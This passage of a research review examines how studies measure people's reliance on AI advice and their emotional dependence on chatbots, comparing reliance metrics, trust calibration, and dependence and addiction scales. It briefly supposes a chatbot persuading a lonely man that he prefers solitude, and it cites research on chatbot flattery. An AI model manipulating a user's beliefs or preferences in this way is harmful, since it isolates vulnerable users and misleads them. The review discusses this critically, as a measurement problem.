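Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition confuses two problems. People may misjudge how often the AI system is right, or they may fail to recognise which of its recommendations are right. Confusing the two can produce contradictory advice. In some experiments, people with an AI system did worse than the system alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But most of their losses came from accepting incorrect recommendations, which suggests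 the opposite.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI system's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who knows how accurate the person and the system are and makes the best use of any clues in each case. They divide a person's lost points into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

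To apply this to users A and B, suppose each correct answer earns one point and the cases contain enough clues to identify every error. A rational user would switch in the 30 cases where the AI system is right, giving a reliance level of 60% and a score of 50. A and B each switch in only 24 cases. Someone who switched 24 times, always to a correct answer, would score 44, so both users lose 6 points by switching too rarely. They lose more points by switching in the wrong cases. User A loses another 8, for a score of 36, and user B loses another 24, for a score of 20.

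Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the points a rational user gains over someone who always follows the better of the two sides, which here is 50 − 30, or 20 points. Both users have a reliance loss of 0.3, but A's discrimination loss is 0.4 and B's is 1.2. The two losses may need different remedies. If people misjudge the system's accuracy, designers can tell them what it is. If they know its accuracy but still follow it in the wrong cases, better explanations or stronger incentives to think about each case may help.

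The result depends heavily on how many clues the cases contain. If the system's errors followed no detectable pattern, a rational user would accept all 50 recommendations and score 30. Any rejection would be a mistake, even when the advice turned out to be wrong. User A scored 36, which suggests that the cases contained some clues or that A was lucky. Researchers who use this method therefore have to estimate what people could have known, which is harder than checking whether the system was right.

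### Three competing definitions

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance. They screened 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured it from people's decisions.

They found three views. Ten studies took the "traditional view", which compares the final answer with the advice and disregards the first answer. Another ten took the appropriateness view and used the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two took the dominance view, which classifies the AI system's influence as beneficial or detrimental. The table shows how each view labels four of the eight possible sequences.

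| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

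Rates of overreliance are not comparable between studies that define it differently. Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one study and "beneficial overreliance" in another. Under the traditional view, someone who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it when the system agrees counts as overreliant, although the advice may have changed nothing.

The appropriateness view is the best of the three for detecting whether advice changed an answer. But it leaves out every case in which the system agrees with the user's first answer, which is a serious gap for research on relational harm. A man who thinks his friends ignored him at dinner may become much more certain when a chatbot agrees. His answer has not changed, so neither ratio records the chatbot's influence. Researchers could detect it by comparing his confidence before and after the reply, as Schemmer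 and colleagues did with hotel reviews.

Most of the evidence also comes from settings unlike a private conversation. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices. Most studies measured one-off interactions in which people could accept or reject an answer, and few tracked how reliance develops over time.

### Do trust ratings predict reliance?

Raees and Papangelis also conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A user may report high trust in a system only because it agrees with them. But the review did not pool correlations between ratings and behaviour, so it does not show how weak the relationship is.

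Several experiments have found changes in reliance without a matching change in trust. In the hotel study, people who saw highlighted words followed correct advice more often, but their average trust was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for those who saw none. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or each word.

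People who saw uncertainty marked word by word agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty. People who saw it marked for each step of the reasoning did not agree more often, but they were less likely to open the model's links or search the web. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence in the model's answers or in trust at the end of the study. With 48 people per group and a five-point scale, the study could have missed a small difference in trust. Still, a questionnaire alone would not have shown that some people were checking the answers less.

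People may also rely on a system for reasons unrelated to trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who were comparing explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching staff more than AI but avoided asking staff for help because they feared looking incompetent. They used AI because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them. One student admitted using it "way more than I probably should". Eight students from one field cannot show how common this is, but privacy and constant availability are also reasons to confide in a chatbot. Lowering people's trust may do little to reduce use for these reasons.

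Trust ratings give some indication of how often someone will follow a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.43 with how often people followed AI advice, and explained 18% of the variation. People who reported less trust also made more use of the underlying evidence. But a trust rating does not show whether people follow the system at the right times, because someone who follows mostly correct advice could give the same rating as someone who follows mostly wrong advice.

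### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Some researchers object to the goal of trust calibration as well as to how studies measure it. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibration suits only "small-world" problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and goals are known. Many decisions that people discuss with AI systems are "large-world" problems, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable.

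In one example, a hiker reaches a fork as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI system recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. By the standard of calibration, nothing went wrong, because the hiker trusted a correct answer. But the length of the path was not the most important question, and the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

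Benk and Sokol make two further criticisms of calibration that apply well to companion chatbots. First, calibration requires a stable standard for judging the system, but the system can change that standard by changing what its user believes or wants. For example, a chatbot may persuade a lonely man that he prefers to be alone, and its advice to stay at home then suits his preferences. Second, calibration treats the decision as a choice between accepting and rejecting a recommendation. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI systems help people work out their goals, find alternatives and choose how to make the decision, including whether to delegate it at all. They see this as necessary for "bidirectional" alignment, in which people and AI systems adapt to each other.

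The best reply comes from decision theory. Benk and Sokol discuss the framework of Guo and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, which argues that many experiments never fully specify the decision problem. Hullman and colleagues hold that without a defined payoff and a statement of what participants could have known, researchers can describe what people did but have no rigorous basis for calling it a mistake. On this view, the experimenter in the hiker example scored the wrong outcome. If the payoff had been to get home uninjured, the advice to take the shorter path would have scored badly.

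Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has settled what the problem is, which is often the hardest part. They are right about many personal decisions. A man who is unsure whether to keep his friends can't tell an experimenter how much each outcome is worth to him. But judging a decision process also requires a standard. We can say the hiker considered too few options only if we have some idea which options were worth considering, and that usually depends on their likely results. Benk and Sokol concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury.

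Calibration seems a reasonable goal for the parts of a conversation that have a correct answer, but it is a poor goal for a person's whole relationship with a chatbot. If a chatbot tells someone in distress which medicines are safe to combine, or whether a crisis line is open at night, that person's trust should match the chatbot's accuracy.

### When there is no right answer

If the man from the dinner asks whether to see his friends next week, a researcher cannot calculate his relative AI reliance, because nobody knows which answer is correct. He may also have no first answer, since people often ask for advice before they have made up their minds. And if he only wants comfort, the chatbot may give no advice to accept or reject. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that overreliance is harder to detect in life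 choices and ethical judgements because there is no clear benchmark, and that it may have more serious consequences there.

Researchers can calculate the weight of advice without a right answer. They could ask the man before and after the conversation how much his friends were to blame, and have independent raters judge how much the chatbot blamed them. The result would show how far he moved towards the chatbot's view, but not whether he should have. To judge that, researchers have proposed several substitutes for a right answer.

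Some studies compare a chatbot's advice with the judgement of other people, such as the Reddit verdicts in the experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, describes related work that compares models' advice with crowdsourced human advice. Crowd verdicts let researchers test many models on the same disputes. But a crowd reads only one person's account, may share the same prejudices, and doesn't know the people involved. Its verdict is stronger evidence that a chatbot is unusually lenient than that a particular user was wrong.

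Another substitute is the user's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 121 people a 21-item questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, one advisor would recommend keeping the time with the children because they need their parents present. Another would recommend the same choice because it left the participant free for a bigger job later. The third would recommend the promotion because the extra money would help the family.

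Participants most often chose to consult the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40% of the choices, about 10 percentage points more than the advisor that matched only their decision and 8 more than the one that matched both. This preference weakened when participants considered the same advisors for new tasks. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% when the advisor would act on their behalf.

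This result may not show that people welcome disagreement from an advisor who understands what they care about. Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the values questionnaire, so participants may not have seen the recommendation as disagreement. The study also measured which advisors people wanted, not which ones helped them. Matching the user's values is a doubtful standard for judging a chatbot that reinforces the user's wish to avoid other people.

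A test could also vary the quality of the reasons instead of the correctness of the advice. *Tailored to you* cites a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI system justified it badly. This design keeps much of the logic of the judge-advisor task. If people accept well-reasoned and badly reasoned advice equally often, they are not evaluating it. Researchers could calculate a d′, with good and bad reasons in place of right and wrong answers. The weakness is that bad reasons can accompany good advice, and a fluent chatbot can give plausible reasons for bad advice.

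Benk and Sokol's proposal would shift attention to how the person reached the decision. For the man with the chatbot, a researcher could record whether he considered that his friends might have been distracted, thought about speaking to them, or asked anyone else. Independent raters could code this from a transcript without deciding whether he should go to the next dinner. Researchers would still need to show that people who deliberate this way end up better off.

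Finally, researchers can ask people what they did with the advice and how it turned out. According to *Tailored to you*, Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Such reports establish that the advice affects people's lives, but not that following it was a mistake. Showing that would require measuring later outcomes, such as whether a friendship survived, and including a comparison group that received different advice or none.

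None of these substitutes works well for comfort, because a person who feels better after a conversation may not have accepted any claim. For a related reason, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues distinguish overreliance on tasks, which is a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from emotional overdependence, which is an inappropriate attachment that may displace human relationships. Some researchers instead look for compulsive or exclusive use, and others ask users whether they feel able to do without the chatbot.

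## How do questionnaires measure emotional dependence, and do they capture it?

A good questionnaire on emotional dependence would include items on the need for comfort or connection, distress at losing the AI system, and difficulty stopping use. It would also measure the need for comfort separately from the need for help with homework. Few existing questionnaires do both. Most are based on older research on addiction or human relationships, although some newer scales were developed from interviews with people who use AI.

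### Scales based on addiction

The psychologist Mark Griffiths describes behavioural addictions in terms of six components. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies these components to chatbots. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has one item for each component, and in 2023 Hu, Mao and Kim adapted it into a six-item scale for conversational AI. The table shows how two invented people might rate each item of such a scale from 1 to 5.

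| Component | Meaning | Novelist | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts | 5 | 2 |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | 4 | 2 |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | 5 | 3 |
| Withdrawal | Cutting down brings on negative emotions | 2 | 4 |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 1 | 4 |
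| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 18 | 18 |

A dependence questionnaire can give the same score, 18 out of 30, to a novelist who drafts her books with a chatbot, thinks about them all day and enjoys the work, and to a student who misses classes to talk to a chatbot, feels wretched without it and has failed to cut back. Only the student seems to have a problem. Some of the components being measured may be poor signs of a problem. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale for Chinese college students* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Fournier and colleagues which suggests that salience and tolerance are peripheral to problematic social media use.

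The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items and follows the criteria for Internet Gaming Disorder in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A diagnosis of that disorder requires meeting at least five of nine criteria, such as loss of control and deceiving others about one's gaming, within 12 months. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, gave young adults a version of the ChatGPT scale. Its items cover losing sleep, putting off necessary tasks, losing interest in other activities, hiding one's use from family or therapists, and turning to chatbots to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Only the last is about comfort, so a high total could come from someone who is attached to a chatbot or from someone who wastes too much time on it.

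### Scales based on human relationships

Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues published the Affective Dependence Scale in 2022 to measure emotional dependence on other people. In the version for chatbots, people rate whether they always need chatbots to be available and whether they could bear to lose access. These items are close to the definition of emotional dependence, but others became unclear when the scale was adapted from people to software. One is about feeling "an unbearable emptiness" when a chatbot distances itself. A partner can become distant, but it is unclear what this would mean for ChatGPT, unless an update made its replies colder. Another item is about needing chatbots "more than others". This could mean needing chatbots more than other people need them, or needing chatbots more than one needs other people. Only the second reading would suggest that a chatbot had displaced human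 company.

Other researchers have adapted measures of attachment, the bond that leads someone to seek closeness and comfort from a particular person. Yang and Oshio's 2025 Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) measures attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance separately. One anxiety item is about often wanting the AI to express intimacy and commitment, and one avoidance item is about preferring to keep a distance from it. Neither anxiety nor avoidance is quite the same as dependence. For example, a user who is sure the chatbot will answer may feel no anxiety about the relationship and still be unable to sleep without talking to it.

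A 2025 scale by Hu and colleagues comes closer to capturing emotional dependence because it includes distress at separation from the AI. Its other three parts cover seeking closeness to the AI, turning to it when upset, and relying on it for the security to face the world. A 2026 scale by Kasturiratna and Hartanto includes the use of AI in place of human company (social substitution), which addiction scales usually leave out.

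### Scales written for AI

Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, distinguish functional dependence, such as relying on AI to draft emails, from socio-emotional dependence, such as seeking comfort and companionship from it. The Large Language Model Dependency Scale (LLM-D12) makes a similar division, with six items on "instrumental dependency" and six on "relationship dependency", which people rate from 1 to 6. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, point out that a scale with one total may give the same score to someone who uses a language model intensively to save time and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness.

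*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) lists all the items. The instrumental items include feeling uneasy about making decisions without the model and feeling less confident without it. Five of the six relationship items are about sharing private details, treating the model as a genuine companion, feeling less alone, having less need to talk to others, and finding socialising more interesting because of the model. The sixth is reverse-worded and is about using the model solely as a tool.

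The items on unease are therefore all in the instrumental half, and no relationship item is about distress at losing the model or difficulty stopping. The scale separates work from companionship well, but its relationship half seems to measure companionship rather than dependence, a flaw similar to that of the invented Chatbot Dependence Scale. Tran and colleagues themselves say that dependency on language models is not inherently dysfunctional.

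Other scales written for AI still borrow much of their content from addiction research. Goh, Hartanto and Majeed's 11-item Generative AI Dependency Scale (2025) covers preoccupation, negative consequences and discomfort when access is limited. *Development and Validation of the AI Dependence Scale for Chinese Undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents a 22-item scale that covers emotional, functional and cognitive dependence as well as loss of control.

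A dependence questionnaire can lose its emotional content during development, as the Conversational AI Dependence Scale did. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked 64 students to rate their dependence on AI from 1 to 9, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the group's average of 7.88. The team drew on these interviews and existing addiction scales to write 51 items in eight groups, one of which was about virtual intimacy. They then used factor analysis on answers from 547 students to remove items that did not fit clearly into one factor. The remaining 20 items form four factors: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. None of them is about intimacy, although the team had criticised earlier scales for overlooking what is distinctive about AI. Apart from some content about mental laziness, the four factors could equally describe dependence on a phone.

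Two scales from 2026 keep the emotional content. In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) presented a five-item scale meant to measure emotional dependence separately from task use and time spent. They tested it on 5,855 people and found a single factor that held across sexes and stages of schooling. This is the most direct attempt so far to measure emotional dependence alone. But a single factor shows only that answers to the items vary together, and researchers still need to test whether high scorers struggle when they lose access to the chatbot.

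The Human-AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) measures emotional bonding with AI, which is broader than emotional dependence. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 adults who had emotional relationships with AI, 35 of whom described theirs as romantic. Of the 52, 33 described negative reactions when the AI became unavailable or lost its memory of them. The team turned such accounts into a 20-item questionnaire with five items on each of four topics: emotional realism (the sense that the connection is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. The separation anxiety items come closest to measuring emotional dependence. The total score does not measure it, because a person can confide in an AI and believe the bond is real without being distressed by its absence. The team treats bonding as neither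 good nor bad in itself.

| Scale | Items | Factors | People tested | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHARS (as used by Chen, Xue and colleagues) | 7 | Attachment anxiety, attachment avoidance | 474 Chinese users with an emotional bond to AI | 0.89 and 0.74 |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification, negative impact | 687 Chinese students | 0.86 |
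| AI Dependence Scale for undergraduates | 22 | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, loss of control | Two samples of 400 Chinese students | 0.87 |
| LLM-D12, Spanish | 12 | Instrumental, relationship | 386 adults in Spain | 0.86 and 0.85 |
| LLM-D12, Turkish | 11 | Instrumental, relationship | 387 adults in Turkey | 0.83 and 0.88 |
| Five-item emotional dependence scale | 5 | One | 5,855 people | Described as "strong" |
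| HAABI | 20 | Emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment, romantic intimacy | 673 Chinese users | 0.91 |

Nearly all of these alphas are good by the usual conventions, so they offer little help in choosing between scales with such different content.

### When the items do not fit the label

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, nearly all of them surveys. Most were cross-sectional, questioning people at a single point in time. Seventeen came from China, and 20 recruited university students. The review compared what each study claimed to measure with the content of its items.

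Many teams had adapted scales for social media, smartphones, mobile apps or computers. A 2024 study of Replika users by Marriott and Pitardi took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. An item's content matters more than its origin, and Dagnino and colleagues judged that study to be one of only three in the review that measured dependence as an emotional bond. Five others set out to study emotional dependence or attachment but used measures of addictive behaviour. If lonely people score higher on such a measure, that shows they report more compulsive use, which is not the same as being attached to a chatbot.

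One of the three recurring faults the review identifies is that some scales combine different things in a single score. For example, a 2025 study by Long and colleagues combined items about finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT with items about seeing it as an intimate friend and always preferring it as a source of information. A student who finds ChatGPT more convenient than a search engine would score higher for dependence because of the last item.

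Other scales have items that do not match their labels. The 18-item LLMs Dependence Scale has a factor called "functional dependence", which largely reflects trust in what the model writes. In addiction research, the same phrase describes dependence that impairs a person's functioning, so a reader who knew only the label could mistake a user who trusts the model for one who is impaired.

Researchers also reuse scales for purposes that the original authors did not test. In 2024, Morales-García and colleagues developed the scale of Dependence on AI. Its five components include concern about one's relevance and performance, the need to maintain an up-to-date image, and fear of becoming obsolete. These seem closer to anxiety about falling behind than to dependence. Five other studies in the review used the scale, some to study compulsive use and at least one to study overreliance on AI for thinking.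 These studies set out to measure different things, although the shared questionnaire makes their results look comparable.

Dagnino and colleagues sorted the items by their own judgement, and another team might classify some differently, but many items are worded plainly enough for readers to check the faults themselves. The review also shows how weak the evidence is that high scores lead to harm. Across its studies, dependence often occurred alongside depression, loneliness and social anxiety, but a survey at one point in time cannot show which came first.

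### People who call themselves dependent

Another way to check a scale is to give it to people who say they are dependent. Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 people in the US aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Participants explained in their own words what AI dependence meant, and rated how much they agreed that they were dependent themselves. The researchers classed 74 people as dependent because they agreed somewhat or strongly, and compared their answers to items from existing scales with those of the other 216.

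On every dependence measure, both groups were on average on the "disagree" side. The table shows the median answers to some of the items.

| Item is about | Range of answers | Self-described dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always needing chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Being emotionally dependent on chatbots | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| Relying too much on chatbots | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
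| Finding it hard to control one's use | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| Becoming fully absorbed | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |

Milton and colleagues conclude that the measures do not match young people's experience of dependence. In written answers, participants described using chatbots constantly and for everything, saving time, and handing over schoolwork, decisions and emotional problems to them. They worried that their abilities were fading. One felt unable to make a decision without consulting a chatbot, and another felt almost helpless when facing a new problem. The scales have few items on any of this, so they miss an important part of dependence if it includes losing confidence in one's own abilities.

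The results may also reflect different meanings of "dependent." To encourage balanced answers, the questionnaire included the example of people being "dependent" on glasses to see. Someone who is dependent on a chatbot in that sense may need it for every assignment without craving or feeling attached to it, and should score low on a scale of emotional dependence. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for reasons related to companionship.

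This second reading seems better for emotional dependence. When participants rated directly whether they were emotionally dependent, the typical response in both groups was the strongest possible disagreement, which matches the scale's results. The complaint is stronger against broader scales of "AI dependence", because these are meant to measure the kind of reliance participants described, and many participants who called themselves dependent did not agree that they relied on chatbots too much.

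People who described themselves as more dependent tended to score higher on the items in the table, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.50, although most of them still scored near the bottom. Some participants' reliance does sound emotional, which can't be seen from the medians. One described having to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious, and another turned to chatbots over people they knew.

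A stronger test would recruit people who use a companion chatbot for comfort and have tried and failed to stop. If they also scored low, the problem would clearly be with the scales.

### The dispute over addiction

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) makes the critics' most direct case against treating heavy chatbot use as an addiction. The authors counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that a behaviour should count as addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment (being unable to manage ordinary parts of life). They found no robust evidence of this for chatbots. They add that new technologies have often caused moral panics, and that a mistaken diagnosis could lead to unnecessary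 treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

Dagnino and colleagues share part of this concern. They suggest that much of what researchers call AI dependence may be sensible delegation, like relying on a calculator. They also object that a scale modelled on addiction assumes that problematic AI use has the same structure as problematic gambling or gaming, when it should test this. A questionnaire that covers only salience, withdrawal and the other components of addiction cannot show whether a different set of symptoms would describe users better.

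By contrast, Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that ChatGPT could encourage addictive behaviour because it gives personalised, validating replies and can absorb people so deeply that they lose track of time. They link this absorption to tolerance and to conflict with other priorities. But people also lose track of time in a good novel, so absorption alone is weak evidence of addiction. Their position is closer to the critics' than their paper's title suggests, because they use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour rather than a formal diagnosis, and accept that relying on ChatGPT for company does not inherently lead to it.

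The strongest evidence for the defenders comes from users who say they have a problem. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums describing addictive chatbot use. Users reported symptoms that match the components of addiction, including conflict with other parts of their lives and relapse after trying to stop. The researchers acknowledge the danger of treating everyday behaviour as illness, but point out that leaving real problems undiagnosed is also harmful.

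The team searched for posts containing words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and kept those that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so they were bound to find many that resembled addiction. The study therefore cannot show how common such problems are, or whether addiction is the best description of them. It does show that some people describe losing control of their chatbot use and suffering as a result, which counts against any claim that the whole idea is a moral panic.

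Shen and colleagues also describe three types of problem among these users: escapist roleplay, in which people immerse themselves in fictional worlds; pseudosocial companionship, in which the chatbot serves as a friend or partner; and the "epistemic rabbit hole", in which people compulsively pursue questions and information. Only companionship fits the usual idea of emotional dependence. People with different types reported that different remedies helped. For instance, replacing the chatbot with another activity may work better for roleplay. A counsellor could not tell from a single addiction score which type of problem a person had.

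Some users seem to have lost control, but the scales are unreliable for estimating how many, because people can score highly without being impaired. One remedy would be to require specific components rather than treat them all as interchangeable. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, for example, requires impaired control, giving gaming priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite negative consequences. Under a similar rule, the novelist in the earlier example would not count as addicted, however much she thought about her chatbot.

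Even an improved addiction scale would miss some relational harm. The man whose friends stopped inviting him might talk to his chatbot for only 20 minutes a night. He would score low on tolerance because he does not need longer and longer conversations, and low on relapse because he has never tried to cut back. Dagnino and colleagues similarly warn that tolerance and withdrawal are poorly suited to detecting a preference for AI over human company. To find people like him, researchers need items about whom people turn to and whom they have stopped seeing.

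### What people can report about themselves

All these scales depend on self-report, which can be wrong in either direction. Some people may understate their attachment out of embarrassment. For example, an item about hiding chatbot use from family works only if people who hide it will admit it to a researcher. Anonymous surveys, such as the one by Milton and colleagues, reduce this problem but do not remove it. Other people may overstate their dependence because they have read alarming stories about AI addiction and recognise themselves in them.

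Some items are also hard to answer accurately. A person who rates whether they could bear to lose a chatbot is usually predicting their reaction to something that has never happened to them, and they may overestimate or underestimate how upset they would be. Researchers could test these predictions by questioning users before and after an outage or a planned break.

Research on people's knowledge of AI suggests that self-ratings can be very inaccurate. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that measured this knowledge by both self-rating and objective test. The average correlation between the two was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. People who thought they knew a lot about AI scored hardly better on the tests than anyone else. The three studies came from one research programme, and people may find it easier to know their own feelings than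 to judge their own knowledge. But dependence scales also include items about control and consequences, where friends' accounts or usage records might differ from the user's answers.

### Correlations that come from the method

When the same person answers two questionnaires in one sitting, their scores can correlate for reasons unrelated to what the questionnaires measure. The person may tend to choose high numbers, or may be in a bad mood that affects every answer. Suppose dependence and loneliness are unrelated, but 20% of the variance in each score comes from the same tendency to choose high numbers. If nothing else connects the two scores, they will correlate at 0.2. With several hundred participants, that correlation would be statistically significant, and a researcher might report that dependent people are lonelier.

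Chen, Wang and colleagues checked for this problem with Harman's single-factor test, which applies factor analysis to all the answers in a survey to see whether one factor explains most of the variance. In their two samples, the largest factor explained 37% and 33% of the variance. Both figures were below the usual threshold of 40%, so the team concluded that the data had no such bias. But passing the test is weak evidence that the answers are free of bias, because a response habit that accounts for 20% of the variance could go undetected and still create a false correlation.

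One traditional safeguard is to word some items in the opposite direction, so that a person who agrees with everything does not get an extreme score. Researchers have had trouble using these items in dependence scales. Chen, Xue and colleagues removed all the reverse-worded items from their inventory because they formed a separate factor, a problem that may also affect the standard trust scale. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues dropped the LLM-D12's only reverse-worded item, which was about using the model solely as a tool. Both decisions gave the scales a cleaner structure, but they also left every item worded in the same direction, so a habit of agreeing raises both the score and Cronbach's alpha.

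Correlations can also arise because two questionnaires have similar content. In one of their samples, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that students with higher dependence scores reported more difficulties with friends, family and studies. But the dependence scale has a factor about negative effects on relationships and other activities, and the measure of difficulties has items about seeing offline friends less and growing distant from family. Students who report such problems on one questionnaire will probably report them on the other.

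The wording of items can also make a bond look beneficial. Chen, Xue and colleagues found that HAABI scores correlated at 0.53 with flourishing, a measure of meaning, optimism and other aspects of a good life. However, they had reworded the flourishing items so that participants rated whether interacting with the AI gave their life meaning or made them more optimistic. People who love their AI partner are likely to agree with such items, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether their lives are going well. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

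The studies of the scales described here relied mainly on other questionnaires for evidence of criterion validity. Data from outside the survey would be better evidence, such as attendance records, a friend's account of how often they see the respondent, or sleep recorded by a wristband.

### Scores bunched at the bottom

In the survey by Milton and colleagues, the median answer to many items was 1, the lowest possible. This floor effect is not necessarily a fault, because most people who use a chatbot for coursework probably have no emotional dependence to report, but it makes averages misleading.

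Researchers need to report how many people gave each answer to a questionnaire item as well as the average, because the average can hide a rise in serious distress. Suppose a five-point item asks about being unable to bear losing a chatbot. If 90 of 100 users answer 1 and 10 answer 4, the average is 1.30. If five more people have moved from 1 to 4 a year later, the number reporting serious distress has risen by half, but the average has risen only to 1.45. The average would be the same if those five had stayed at 1 and 15 others had moved from 1 to 2, which would be much less worrying.

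Groups with the same median can still differ. On the item about being unable to bear losing access, the median was 1 both for people who called themselves dependent and for everyone else, but the two groups differed significantly because answers above 1 were more common among the self-described dependent. Floor effects also limit experiments that use these scales to measure change over time. Someone who starts at the lowest score cannot go any lower, so a trial may not detect a reduction in dependence from a safer chatbot, even if it could detect an increase.

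Researchers can avoid floor effects by recruiting people who are heavily involved with AI. Tran and colleagues required participants to either use a language model almost daily or feel significantly dependent on one. Chen, Xue and colleagues tested the factors of their inventory only on the 474 users who saw AI as a confidant, friend, partner or family member. Such samples provide enough variation in scores to analyse, but the results may not apply to ordinary users.

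Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. On the HAABI, which runs from 1 to 5, people who saw AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, while those who saw it as a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17, with a standard deviation of only 0.39. The inventory easily separates these two groups, as expected, because people who call an AI their partner will naturally agree with statements about intimacy. But most of the attached users have similar scores near the top, which leaves little room to distinguish someone who is fond of an AI companion from someone who cannot cope without it.

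## What have controlled experiments found about dependence?

Unlike a one-off survey, a controlled experiment can separate the effects of chatbots from the reasons people turn to them. Researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use different kinds. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so any later difference is probably due to the assignment. In trials lasting two to four weeks, warmer chatbots made people somewhat more attached to them. Results differ between trials on whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier.

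### Assigned use and chosen use

In one of the largest trials, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants either typed or spoke, and ChatGPT answered the speakers in a neutral or an engaging voice. The researchers paired each of these three modes with open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people each. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence (with the chatbot version of the Affective Dependence Scale) and problematic use (with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale).

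In its revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant effect of voice or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. The first version, from March 2025, had reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though less so among heavy users, and that conversation type had small effects. The design made false positives likely, because comparing two voices with text, and two kinds of conversation with open-ended chat, on four outcomes takes 16 tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

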